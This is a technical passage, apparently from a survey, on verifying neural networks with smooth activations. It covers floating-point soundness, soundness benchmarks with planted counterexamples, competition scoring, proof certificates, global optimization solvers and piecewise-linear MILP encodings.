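A correct proof about the exact function may not cover the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that floating-point results depend on the precision and on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers together first gives 1.0000001. A GPU may add the terms of a long sum in a different order from a CPU, and so produce a different output from the same weights and input.

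Running the same inputs on both machines shows typical differences, but not the largest possible one. Proving a stronger specification, h(x) > δ, solves this if δ is at least as large as the rounding error that the deployed network can accumulate. Fixing the software version and hardware helps, but the proof must still allow for that setup's rounding.

Analysing the network's actual code would avoid the mismatch, but general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Practitioners therefore use exact-arithmetic models or testing instead.

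### Impossible counts and planted counterexamples

Comparing the number of reported proofs with the number of images on which an attack fails can reveal false proofs. Wu and colleagues reported 96 proofs for the Sigmoid 9×100 network, but Shi and colleagues noted that an attack leaves at most 92 possible. If both groups used the same network, images and ε, at least four images have both a "proof" and a counterexample. We can't tell from the counts alone whether the proofs are wrong or the setups differed.

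This check only works where an attack succeeds. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test for the other cases by training networks with hidden counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify a chosen input near the edge of the allowed box by a small margin, and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including one attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks, and any verifier that reports a proof on one of these instances is wrong.

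Most of the networks use ReLU, but two use tanh, two use sigmoid and two are vision transformers, whose attention layers contain smooth operations. On these six networks, only the 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs:

| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs by Marabou 2023 | Ordinary instances proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 18 | 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Sigmoid | 11 | 0 | 2 of 20 |
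| Vision transformer | 20 | 19 | 0 of 20 |

Marabou's developers suspected that its false proofs came from its interaction with the quadratic-programming engine of Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the cause remained unknown. The 2024 version reported no false proofs on the tanh and sigmoid networks, but it did not support the transformers.

α,β-CROWN reported no false proofs here, but the last column shows that it also proved almost none of the ordinary instances, which have no planted counterexample. A tool that proves nothing on a network can't fail this test, so the absence of false proofs is only weak evidence of soundness on smooth activations.

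α,β-CROWN and a second verifier, NeuralSAT, did report false proofs on ReLU networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that the pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. Two verifiers that agree may simply have inherited the same mistake.

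The benchmark detects large errors much better than small ones. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately shrank the input box and the intervals inside the network, neither tool reported a false proof until the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%. Rounding errors are far smaller, so passing this test provides almost no information about them.

### When a counterexample depends on the machine

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, normally settles disagreements by running the network on the submitted counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but not on another because of rounding. The organizers therefore published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation on their own machine and one that allowed a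 tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

The choice determined how known false proofs were scored. That year's competition included a ReLU version of SoundnessBench in which every instance had a counterexample. NeuralSAT reported 12 instances as verified, and CORA, another verifier, reported 18. All 30 claims earned points under the exact rule, but with the tolerance, the organizers accepted counterexamples to them and penalized all 30.

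A tolerance can also lead a judge to penalize a correct proof. With the constant 0.3002835, the example's minimum margin is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the specification is true. But at x = −0.5306 the margin is below 10⁻⁶, so a judge who allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept this input as a counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie within the allowed region, with no tolerance, and the organizers run the network on it using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes neural networks, on a CPU. If the output violates the specification without any tolerance, the counterexample overrules another tool's proof. If the output counts as a violation only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands. Borderline cases can still depend on how ONNX Runtime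 rounds.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could instead output a certificate, a record of the proof that a smaller, independent program can check without relying on the search that found it. For branch-and-bound, the certificate would list the pieces, the bounding lines and any multipliers. The checker would confirm that the pieces cover all inputs, that every line is on the correct side of its curve, and that the resulting bounds are positive.

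For the piece of the example with z1 in [−2, −1], two lines with rounded coefficients are enough:

- tanh(z1) ≥ 0.202z1 − 0.603
- tanh(z2) ≤ 0.599z2 − 0.162, for z2 in [−1, −0.5]

Substituting them gives h(x) ≥ −0.195x − 0.091, which is at least 0.0065 for x in [−1, −0.5]. Rounding the coefficients to three decimals in the safe direction reduces the bound by about 0.001. The program needs tanh only at the two endpoints to check the upper line, because the curve is convex between them. It needs a guaranteed value of tanh near −1.438 to check the lower line, because that is where the line is closest to the curve.

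Certificates for ReLU networks are simpler because each piece involves only linear inequalities, so the checker never has to evaluate a curve. In 2022, Isac, Barrett and colleagues made a verifier for piecewise-linear networks produce such certificates. Zhou and colleagues point out that these proofs are tied to one base verifier and can't be used to test most others.

The competition does not yet require certificates for reported proofs. Kaulen and colleagues called requiring them a longer-term goal in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues repeated this in 2026. Neither group mentions a certificate system for smooth activations, so claims about sigmoid, tanh or GELU networks will usually have to be reported without a certificate.

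### A checklist for a claim of verification

- Find the exact network file, input region and specification. A proof for one value of ε does not cover a larger one.
- Ask for the lowest bound among the discarded pieces. If it is close to the rounding error, have the proof rechecked in 64-bit arithmetic, or preferably with outward rounding.
- Check whether the tool guarantees soundness under rounding, and on which hardware.
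- Run a strong attack on the instances reported as proved. One valid counterexample is enough to refute a claim.
- If a second tool confirms the result, find out whether the two share a bounding library or a solver.
- Look for soundness tests on the same activation and layer types, and check that the tool could prove anything there.
- Compare the proved margin with the rounding error of the deployed network, on the machine that will run it.
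- If there is a certificate, run the checker yourself.

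## Using general global-optimization solvers

GenBaB and similar verifiers are designed mainly for neural networks, whereas general global-optimization solvers accept almost any formula and search for its minimum. To verify a specification, the user can have such a solver minimize the margin h over the input region and stop once the lower bound on h is positive. The user can also add the constraint h(x) ≤ 0 and have the solver search the region for any input that satisfies it. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the specification holds.

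Most of these solvers handle mixed-integer nonlinear problems, which may contain both continuous and integer variables, though a smooth network needs only continuous ones. The user can write the network with a variable for every neuron (the full-space form) or only for the inputs (the reduced-space form), and this choice can change the running time by several orders of magnitude.

### A variable and an equation for every neuron

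In the full-space form, the example network has five variables and four equations:

- z1 = 2x and z2 = x
- y1 = tanh(z1) and y2 = tanh(z2)
- minimize y1 − y2 + 0.35, for x in [−1, 1]

The solver keeps the two linear equations unchanged and replaces each tanh equation with a relaxation that allows any point (z, y) between two bounding curves. If these curves are the envelopes of tanh, the root bound is −0.058, the same as with the best tuned lines.

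The solver may then split the range of any variable. Splitting z1 has the same effect as in GenBaB. The solver can also split the output y1. The piece y1 ≤ −0.5 implies z1 ≤ −0.549, so the solver can shorten the interval of z1 as well.

A network with n inputs and N neurons has n + 2N variables in this form. An MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons therefore has 784 + 1,200 = 1,984 variables. The running time of branch-and-bound can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The solver also needs a finite range for every variable before it can construct the envelopes. Schweidtmann and Mitsos point out that users struggle to supply tight ranges for variables deep inside a network.

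### Only the inputs as variables

The reduced-space form of the example has one variable, x, and no equations. The solver treats the network as a single function of its inputs and computes a convex lower curve and a concave upper curve for the output. It builds these curves by moving forward through the network, applying rules that Garth McCormick published in 1976.

For a weighted sum, the sign of each weight determines which curve to use, as in linear bound propagation. For an activation f, if the pre-activation z lies between q₁ and q₂ at a given input, the lower curve for f(z) at that input is the smallest value that the convex envelope of f takes between q₁ and q₂. Tanh always increases, so this is the envelope's value at q₁. For GELU on [−3, 3] with q₁ = −2 and q₂ = 1, it is GELU's minimum value, about −0.17, which GELU reaches between q₁ and q₂.

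In the example, the resulting lower curve for h is the convex envelope of tanh(z1) at 2x, minus the concave envelope of tanh(z2) at x, plus 0.35. Its minimum is again −0.058.

The reduced-space form makes the search much smaller, but in deeper networks its relaxation can be looser because McCormick's rules, like the BBPS shortcut, miss cancellation between neurons. In the earlier example, where two pre-activations both equal tanh(z1), these rules also allow a difference of −0.398. The full-space form uses the same variable y1 for both, so the difference is zero.

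### How MAiNGO searches

MAiNGO, an open-source solver developed at RWTH Aachen University, uses the reduced-space form. By default, it draws a line or plane that touches the convex lower curve at the centre of the current input box and never rises above it. It then solves a linear program with these planes instead of minimizing the curve directly. The slope of such a plane is called a subgradient.

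In the example, the tangent at x = 0 is 0.347x + 0.096. Its minimum, −0.251 at x = −1, is the root bound from linear bound propagation. Adding a tangent at x = −1 raises the bound to −0.115, and another at the new minimum, x = −0.610, raises it to −0.074. More tangents bring the bound as close to −0.058 as desired, but each one makes the linear program larger.

MAiNGO then looks for a good solution with a local optimizer and picks the box with the lowest bound. It tries to shrink this box by finding the smallest and largest value each input can take without violating the relaxed constraints, then cuts it in half along its longest side.

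This bound tightening can prove the example without a single split. If we add the constraint h(x) ≤ 0, any counterexample must also make the tangent line zero or negative. The table applies this repeatedly, with one tangent at the centre of each remaining range:

| Remaining range of x | Linear lower bound on h | Where the line allows h ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.347x + 0.096 | x ≤ −0.278 |
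| [−1, −0.278] | −0.144x − 0.082 | x ≥ −0.568 |
| [−0.568, −0.278] | 0.214x + 0.144 | Nowhere |

The last line is at least 0.023 on the whole remaining range, so there is no counterexample. Each round works so well because there is only one input, so a linear inequality directly shortens its range. With thousands of inputs, a linear inequality usually cuts off only a corner of the box and leaves each input's range almost unchanged.

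### The cost of rewriting tanh

A solver that doesn't have tanh built in needs a formula made of functions that it does have, such as

tanh(z) = 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1).

The formula for tanh is exact, but the solver relaxes each operation separately. On [−2, 2], e^(2z) runs from 0.018 to 54.6. The solver bounds it from above with the chord, which equals 27.3 at z = 0, where the true value is 1. It then relaxes the division over this wide range. The resulting bounds on tanh at z = 0 are −0.929 and 0.929, while the envelopes of tanh give −0.199 and 0.199.

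If we rewrite both neurons of the example this way, the root bound drops from −0.058 to −1.173. Combining the worst value of each neuron gave −1.376, so most of the relaxation's benefit is lost. The gap shrinks slowly as the intervals get shorter. On [−0.5, 0.5], the gap at z = 0 is still 0.427 for the formula, compared with 0.018 for the envelopes.

The other three common formulas for tanh are even looser. The exponentials can also cause numerical failures. When Schweidtmann and Mitsos gave their own solver the full-space form with any of the four formulas, it crashed because the exponentials overflowed.

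### Which activations the solvers accept

In 2018, BARON and SCIP had no tanh function, and their interfaces did not let users define one. Both solvers break a formula into elementary operations and introduce an auxiliary variable for each intermediate result. Couenne, an older open-source solver, works the same way, but the experiments below did not include it.

Wilhelm and colleagues later wrote the sigmoid and SiLU as formulas with exponentials for BARON 21.1.13 and SCIP 7.0.3. Neither version supported GELU, whose formula contains the normal distribution function. Both versions are several years old, so newer releases may support different functions.

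MAiNGO has the exact envelopes of tanh, which can be rescaled to give those of the sigmoid. EAGO, an open-source solver written in Julia, also has envelopes for the sigmoid, GELU and SiLU, and can use the reduced-space form.

Gurobi has changed the most. Up to version 11.0, a nonlinear constraint could only set one variable equal to a function of one other variable. Version 12.0 accepts nested formulas of several variables. Version 13.0, released in November 2025, added tanh as a built-in operation, so users no longer have to rewrite it, and deprecated the older one-variable constraints. According to AMPL's *GUROBI Changelog*, the interface between the AMPL modelling language and Gurobi has recognized the sigmoid formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) as the logistic function since December 2025.

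GELU is still awkward to encode because the new operations don't include the normal distribution function. A common approximation of GELU uses tanh instead and differs from the exact curve by less than 0.0005. Some networks use this approximation when they run, so the tanh formula is the right one to verify for them. For a network that uses exact GELU, the proof must also account for the approximation error at every neuron.

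Gurobi 13.0 also has a faster method for continuous nonlinear problems, which users select by setting OptimalityTarget to 1. This method only finds local optima unless the problem is convex, so it can find a counterexample to a specification but can't prove that none exists. Verification therefore requires the global solver. Gurobi's *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* reports that version 13.0 is 2.52 times faster across mixed-integer nonlinear problems in general, but this speedup may not apply to neural networks.

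### The 2018 experiments

Schweidtmann and Mitsos compared MAiNGO with BARON 17.4.1 on four optimization problems that contain trained tanh networks:

- **Peaks:** find the minimum of a test function of two variables, which a network with one hidden layer of 47 neurons had learned.
- **Fermentation:** maximize the yield of gluconic acid, as predicted by a small network with three inputs.
- **Compressors:** divide an air flow between two compressors to minimize their power consumption. Each compressor has its own network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons.
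- **Cumene:** choose five operating conditions for a chemical plant modelled by 14 networks, with 10 to 20 neurons each.

Each run used one processor thread and stopped after 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). BARON ran with each of the four formulas for tanh, and the table shows its fastest result. The MAiNGO columns use the envelopes.

| Problem | Variables, full space | Variables, reduced space | BARON, full space | MAiNGO, full space | MAiNGO, reduced space |
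|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks | 101 | 2 | 21 s | 84 s | 0.44 s |
| Fermentation | 13 | 3 | 0.44 s | 0.59 s | 0.11 s |
| Compressors | 97 | 1 | 25 s | Time limit | 0.23 s |
| Cumene | 794 | 5 | Time limit | Not run | Time limit |

The two MAiNGO columns use the same solver and envelopes, so they show the effect of the formulation alone. On the compressor problem, the full-space run had a gap of 181 between its bounds at the time limit, while the reduced-space run closed the gap in a quarter of a second. The comparison with BARON is less direct because BARON had to use both the full-space formulation and a formula for tanh.

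BARON's solving time depended heavily on the formula used for tanh. On the peaks problem, it took 21 seconds with 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1), but with another formula it hit the time limit with a gap of 0.0003. On the compressor problem, it hit the time limit with the formula that was fastest for peaks and succeeded only with (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1). Users of such a solver should therefore try several formulas before concluding that a network is too hard.

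The choice of formula also affected solving time in the reduced-space form. For the small fermentation network, MAiNGO took 0.11 seconds with the envelopes, 0.91 seconds with the tightest formula, and 13,970 seconds with (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), where it examined 49 million boxes.

No solver finished the cumene problem. BARON never improved its first lower bound. MAiNGO's lower bound rose steadily but slowly, and it rose faster when the solver evaluated the network at the centre of each box instead of running a local optimizer. This change more than doubled the number of boxes it examined. The problem was hard despite having only five inputs, because the relaxations had to pass through many networks and equations.

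Schweidtmann and Mitsos also trained larger networks on the peaks function. MAiNGO optimized over networks with one hidden layer of up to 700 neurons in under 10 seconds. For networks with up to six layers of 20 neurons each, the time grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers. BARON's times followed no clear pattern. It failed to finish on networks with 60, 80, 240, 260 and 340 neurons but did well on one with 700.

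### What better envelopes gained

Wilhelm and colleagues compared EAGO, SCIP and BARON on 100 random networks for each activation. The networks had two to five inputs and one to four hidden layers of two to five neurons, so at most 20 hidden neurons in total. The solvers had 15 minutes to minimize the sum of the outputs over a box. Each cell gives the number of networks solved, followed by the average time in seconds. The average is a geometric mean taken after adding one second to every time, which keeps a few very long runs from dominating it.

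| Activation | EAGO, envelopes | EAGO, formulas | SCIP 7.0.3 | BARON 21.1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 96 (1.1) | 94 (4.2) | 91 (6.4) | 94 (1.5) |
| Softplus | 93 (2.4) | 88 (7.2) | 85 (7.7) | 92 (1.4) |
| SiLU | 91 (5.0) | 78 (36.8) | 64 (43.1) | 87 (9.6) |
| GELU | 76 (19.6) | 59 (82.7) | – | – |

EAGO's two columns differ only in the relaxation. For SiLU, using envelopes instead of McCormick's rules let EAGO solve 13 more networks and cut its average time by a factor of seven. Computing an envelope takes longer than applying McCormick's rules because the program has to find tangent points. For GELU, it takes about 249 microseconds instead of 135. But this is usually a small part of the total time, most of which is spent solving optimization problems at each box.

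BARON was the fastest solver for softplus. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that BARON detected that softplus of a linear function is convex and used this to tighten its bounds. On the other activations, BARON was slower than EAGO with envelopes but much faster than SCIP.

EAGO failed on 24 GELU networks with at most 20 hidden neurons each, even though it had the exact envelopes. These networks have random weights, which may make them harder or easier than trained ones. Wilhelm and colleagues call for a public collection of trained networks to test this.

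In some of the failures, the solver wrongly reported that the problem was infeasible, meaning that no input satisfies the constraints. The only constraints were the ranges of the inputs, so every input within those ranges was feasible. EAGO with envelopes made this error on 4 sigmoid and 7 softplus problems, BARON on 11 problems, and SCIP on 14. Wilhelm and colleagues attribute the errors to rounding in the linear relaxations of badly scaled problems.

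A false report of infeasibility is especially dangerous if the user verifies a specification by adding h(x) ≤ 0 as a constraint, because "infeasible" then counts as a proof. If the user instead minimizes h over a box, an "infeasible" report is obviously wrong. Minimizing h does not rule out other rounding errors, such as a lower bound that is slightly too high.

### Cuts for whole neurons

A solver can use the whole-neuron envelopes of Carrasco and Muñoz to add cuts to its linear program. Cuts are linear inequalities that exclude a proposed solution but no point on the neuron's true graph.

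Take the earlier neuron y = tanh(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Suppose that the linear program proposes x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and y = 0.15. The envelopes of tanh alone allow this point, but the whole-neuron envelope is 0 at that corner. Its tangent plane there gives the cut

y ≤ 0.482x₁ + x₂ + 0.518.

At the proposed point, the right-hand side is 0, so the cut excludes y = 0.15. The cut is also valid everywhere. Increasing x₂ raises tanh by at most the same amount, so the tightest case is x₂ = −1, where the right-hand side is 0.482(x₁ − 1). This is the chord of tanh over [−2, 0], which lies above the curve because tanh is convex on that interval.

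The theorem of Carrasco and Muñoz makes such cuts efficient to find. To test a proposed point, the solver uses the recursive formula to evaluate the whole-neuron envelope there. If the proposed output is outside the envelope, a tangent plane gives a cut. Otherwise, no valid cut for that neuron can exclude the point.

Witte and colleagues measured the effect on running time in MAiNGO 0.10.1, which uses the whole-neuron envelopes directly as relaxations instead of adding cuts. They again used tanh networks trained on the peaks function. With six hidden layers of 20 neurons, the whole-neuron envelopes reduced the number of boxes by 3.4% on average and the running time by 9.7%. With two layers of 60 neurons, the number of boxes hardly changed, but the running time fell by 34%. An earlier version of the study, from April 2025, found whole-neuron envelopes slower, but it used an older version of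 MAiNGO and different hardware. Such differences may therefore depend as much on the implementation as on the mathematics.

Another technique, subgradient tightening, helped far more. MAiNGO normally computes the intervals inside the network by interval arithmetic. Subgradient tightening also minimizes and maximizes the tangent planes of each intermediate result over the input box, and keeps the better interval. If a second-layer neuron had the pre-activation tanh(2x) − tanh(x), interval arithmetic would give [−1.726, 1.726], while the tangents at x = 0 would give [−0.601, 0.601]. Dedicated verifiers already narrow intervals in much the same way, using linear bound propagation.

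On the deepest networks, subgradient tightening reduced time and the number of boxes by up to two orders of magnitude. It helped more with separate envelopes than with whole-neuron envelopes, so separate envelopes with tightening were the fastest combination.

The same was true in a practical problem, designing a Carnot battery, which stores electricity as heat. The model contains 18 networks, each with one hidden layer of five to nine neurons. MAiNGO exceeded the two-hour limit without subgradient tightening. When tightening was used, it finished with both kinds of envelope, and took 9.1% longer with the whole-neuron envelopes.

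### When a global solver is the right tool

A global solver is a good choice for a network with few inputs and few layers, particularly if the network is only one part of a larger model. The compressor problem combines two networks with limits on the flow through each machine, and the user wants the best setting rather than a yes-or-no answer. MAiNGO found a minimum power of 6.20 MW, whereas running the main compressor at its own most efficient point would take 6.61 MW. A dedicated verifier could confirm that no setting uses less than 6.1 MW, but finding the optimum would require repeated queries with different thresholds.

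Global solvers can also handle input regions that are not boxes. A network's predictions are reliable only near its training data, which may form a curved region or separate clusters. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) describe such a region in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* with a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary around the data, and add it as a nonlinear constraint. Solving with their reduced-space form of this constraint was over 3,000 times faster than with common full-space forms. In verification, the same constraint would limit a proof to inputs that resemble the training data. Bound propagation over a box containing this region would also have to cover the rest of the box, where the specification may be false.

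Global solvers are poorly suited to image classifiers and other networks with thousands of inputs. In the reduced-space form, cutting one side of a 3,072-dimensional box barely changes the bound, and in the full-space form, every neuron adds variables. The solvers are also much slower per subproblem. On the cumene problem, MAiNGO processed about 130 boxes per second at best, while β-CROWN, using a GPU, processed over 2,000 branches per second on a CIFAR-10 ReLU network. The problems and hardware differ too much for an exact comparison, but the CIFAR-10 network is far larger.

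The choice is less clear for networks of intermediate size. Both approaches are plausible for a controller with four inputs and two layers of 50 tanh neurons, and none of the studies above compared a current global solver with α,β-CROWN on such a network. The solver also returns the true minimum to within a tolerance, which is useful if the user doesn't yet know what margin to require. α,β-CROWN is likely to be faster if the user only needs a proof.

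Making the network smaller may help more than changing the solver. In *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) removed weights or whole neurons from more than 1,000 ReLU networks and made the optimization 10 to 10,000 times faster. Part of the speedup came from narrower pre-activation intervals. Narrower intervals would also tighten the envelopes of tanh or GELU, but the experiments did not include smooth activations. A proof about a pruned network does not cover the original, so the user has to deploy the pruned version.

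## Fixing the pieces in advance with mixed-integer linear programming

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has a linear objective and linear constraints, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU network fits this form exactly, because a binary variable (0 or 1) can select the active or inactive side of each neuron. A smooth network fits only after the user encloses every activation curve between piecewise-linear bounds. The MILP solver then searches over these pieces, which stay fixed throughout.

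### One tanh neuron in three pieces

Take a tanh neuron with pre-activation z in [−2, 2], and cut the interval at −1 and 1. At the four breakpoints, −2, −1, 1 and 2, tanh is about −0.964, −0.762, 0.762 and 0.964. The encoding gives each breakpoint a weight λ and each piece a binary variable h:

- λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄ = 1, with every λ at least 0
- z = −2λ₁ − λ₂ + λ₃ + 2λ₄
- ŷ = −0.964λ₁ − 0.762λ₂ + 0.762λ₃ + 0.964λ₄
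- h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 1, with every h equal to 0 or 1
- λ₁ ≤ h₁, λ₂ ≤ h₁ + h₂, λ₃ ≤ h₂ + h₃, λ₄ ≤ h₃
- ŷ − 0.082 ≤ y ≤ ŷ + 0.082

If h₃ = 1, the other two binaries are 0, which forces λ₁ and λ₂ to 0. Then z lies in [1, 2] and ŷ lies on the chord of that piece. At z = 1.5, for example, λ₃ and λ₄ are both 0.5 and ŷ is 0.863. The neuron's output y may be anything from 0.781 to 0.945, which includes the true value, 0.905.

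The last line makes the encoding sound, because no chord is more than 0.082 from the curve. The outer chords are off by at most 0.044, so a tighter encoding could give each piece its own limits. On [1, 2] the curve is above its chord, so the limits could be ŷ ≤ y ≤ ŷ + 0.044 if the heights were rounded safely. The current height 0.762 is slightly above tanh(1), so the lower limit would exclude the true value at 1.

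The solver first lets the binaries take fractional values. Any combination of the four weights is then possible, so the relaxation is the convex hull of the four points, widened by 0.082 on each side. Setting h₁ to 1 restricts z to [−2, −1], and setting it to 0 restricts z to [−1, 2]. The solver therefore also splits a pre-activation interval, but only at breakpoints the user chose, and splitting cannot reduce the error below the limits in the encoding.

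A verifier built for ReLU networks can do the same search. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, prove that any continuous chain of segments is a weighted sum of ReLUs. For the three pieces above,

ŷ = −0.762 − 0.202·ReLU(−1 − z) + 0.762·ReLU(z + 1) − 0.559·ReLU(z − 1).

The verifier must also accept a bounded error variable for each neuron. Schwartz and colleagues note that MILP-based tools and Marabou can do this directly, while bound-propagation tools such as CROWN would need code changes.

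### Why an approximation proves nothing

Without its last line, the encoding describes a network that only approximates the original. Tao, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2024), in *Model reduction, machine learning based global optimisation*, use such an encoding to optimize chemical reactors modelled by tanh networks. They add breakpoints until the area between tanh and the chain of segments is below a tolerance. This is adequate for their purpose because a slightly inaccurate optimum can still be a good operating point, but it gives the solver no bound on the error at each point.

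In verification, the same shortcut can produce a false proof. Suppose the example network's constant is 0.30, so h(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.30. The minimum of h is about −0.0003, so the specification is false. Cutting each neuron's interval into four equal pieces and replacing each curve with its chords gives an approximate network that agrees with h at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and is straight in between. Its minimum must be at one of these five inputs, so solving the program exactly amounts to testing h at them. The smallest value is +0.0005, at x = −0.5, so the solver would report that the specification holds.

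Gurobi's older one-variable function constraints carry the same risk when Gurobi replaces the function with fixed segments. Gurobi's *Nonlinear Constraints* gives the example of y = 2x − 1 and y = x², which meet only at x = 1. If the approximation of x² has neighboring breakpoints at 0.9 and 1.1, it equals 1.01 at x = 1, and Gurobi reports that the problem has no solution. If the constraints included h(x) ≤ 0, such a result would be a false proof that h(x) > 0.

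The setting FuncPieceRatio avoids this. A value of 0 makes the chain underestimate the function, and a value of 1 makes the chain overestimate it. Gurobi guarantees both for every supported function except polynomials of degree above 5. Enclosing a neuron requires one chain of each kind and a constraint that y lies between them.

Another setting, FuncPieceError, limits the error of the chain. Gurobi's *FuncPieceError* lists a default of 0.001 and a minimum of 0.000001. The setting applies only when Gurobi chooses pieces by error, either by default or because the user selected that option. Before version 11, according to Gurobi's release notes, the default rule set the total number of pieces mainly from the number of function constraints, so it did not aim for a particular accuracy.

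Even an explicit error limit may not bound the vertical error, which is what a verifier needs. In *FuncPieceError not working as expected*, a thread on Gurobi's support forum, a user of version 10.0.1 asked for an error of at most 20 on x²/2 over [0, 20]. Gurobi used a single segment, which is 50 above the curve at x = 10. A Gurobi employee replied that the program had miscalculated the violation it reported, and that the actual violation was below 20. The segment can be 50 above the curve with a violation below 20 because Gurobi measures a violation as the distance to the nearest point of the curve, which here is only about 4. A sound enclosure needs a limit on the vertical distance. For tanh, whose slope never exceeds 1, the vertical distance is at most √2 times the distance to the nearest point, but it is safest to compute the segments and their errors outside Gurobi.

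### How many pieces a network needs

The earlier limit on a chord's error is M·w²/8, where M is about 0.770 for tanh. To keep the error below 0.001 everywhere, this limit allows equal pieces about √(8 × 0.001/0.770) ≈ 0.102 wide, so covering [−4, 4] takes 79 pieces.

Most of those pieces are shorter than they need to be, because tanh bends much less near 0 and in its tails. Where the second derivative is f″, a piece can be √(8 × 0.001/|f″|) wide. Integrating the inverse of this width over [−4, 4] gives about 37 pieces. About 26 are enough if the segments don't have to meet the curve at the breakpoints, because each can then be off by up to 0.001 in both directions.

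For a network with six layers of 100 neurons, all with the interval [−4, 4], the totals are:

| Choice of pieces | Pieces per neuron | Pieces in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Equal widths | 79 | 47,400 |
| Widths that follow the curve | 37 | 22,200 |
| Segments that may leave the curve | 26 | 15,600 |

The encoding above needs one binary variable per piece. Numbering the pieces in binary would reduce 79 variables per neuron to seven, but the solver would still have 79 pieces to choose from. Making the error 100 times smaller takes ten times as many pieces. Narrower pre-activation intervals need fewer pieces, so it helps to tighten the intervals before choosing the pieces.

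An error of 0.001 at each neuron can produce a different error in the margin. Schwartz and colleagues bound the total error by a weighted sum of the neurons' errors. Each neuron's coefficient combines the sizes of the network's weights and the slopes of the activations between that neuron and the output. Like the bound in the earlier convergence proof, this one ignores cancellation and can be very loose. The MILP solver doesn't rely on it, because the program includes each neuron's error as a variable and the solver finds the worst combination the constraints allow.

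The weighted sum is still useful for deciding which neurons should get more pieces. In the earlier variant 0.1·tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.75, four equal pieces for each neuron give chord errors of 0.082 and 0.023, so the bound on the total error is 0.1 × 0.082 + 0.023, or about 0.031. Moving one piece from the first neuron to the second raises the first error to 0.099 but lowers the second to 0.015, which reduces the bound to about 0.025.

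Schwartz and colleagues automate this choice. For each neuron, they use dynamic programming to find good breakpoints for every number of pieces up to a limit, and they record the error for each number. They then solve an integer program, a version of the knapsack problem, to divide a fixed total number of pieces among the neurons so that the weighted sum of the errors is as small as possible.

They tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every connection has its own learned curve, and measured the width of the proved output range. With an average of five pieces per curve and inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, allocating the pieces this way gave a narrower range than giving every curve the same number on 10 of 13 networks, the same range on one and a wider range on two. On the largest network, with about 22,200 parameters, the width fell from 0.877 to 0.691. Giving every curve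 the same number of pieces did no better than plain interval arithmetic on six of the 13, so a MILP with badly placed pieces can take a lot of computation without improving the result.

For a fourteenth network, with 53,200 parameters, solving took longer than the limit of 1,000 seconds per program for all but the smallest numbers of pieces. The reported ranges are also not strictly guaranteed, because the method samples each curve at 1,000 points and Schwartz and colleagues left out the correction for the curve's behavior between those points. They found the correction negligible in the cases they checked.

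### OVERT

In *OVERT*, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) verify feedback systems with neural-network controllers. Their tool, also called OVERT, breaks the equations of motion into functions of one variable and encloses each one between sound piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds.

On the side of the curve where chords give a sound bound, OVERT places the breakpoints to minimize the area between the chain of chords and the curve. This requires the slope of the curve at each breakpoint to equal the slope of the line between its two neighbours. OVERT solves these equations numerically. A poor solution loosens the bound but keeps it sound, because any chord on that side is valid.

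On the other side, OVERT uses tangents. It requires the chain to meet the curve where the curve changes from convex to concave, so that the chain is continuous there. With two segments on each side of 0, the upper chain for tanh over [0, π/2] consists of the tangents at the two endpoints. These tangents meet at z = 0.794, where they are 0.133 above the curve, so a continuous chain needs several segments to be tight.

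To protect against rounding, OVERT also moves both chains slightly away from the curve and uses the solver's proved bound on the optimum, rather than the best solution found, as the edge of the region the machine can reach.

The main experiments used ReLU controllers, so the smooth functions were in the physics. The pendulum's controller has two layers of 25 neurons. The other system, TORA, is a cart steadied by a rotating weight, and its controller has three layers of 25. OVERT can either compute the region a system can reach or check directly whether it can reach an unsafe state. The table compares both methods with NNV, which computes reachable regions, and dReal, a general nonlinear constraint solver that splits variable ranges as it searches.

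| System | OVERT, region | OVERT, direct question | NNV | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 25 steps | 99 s | 77 s | 483 s, not proved | Over 12 hours |
| TORA, 15 steps | 232 s | 79 s | Over 12 hours | 12,655 s |

OVERT proved the property in all four runs. Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for discrete time steps to NNV, so the results may not reflect NNV's best performance. Answering the direct question instead of computing the region can save far more time on larger controllers. For TORA with three layers of 100 neurons, it took under 9 minutes instead of over 18 hours.

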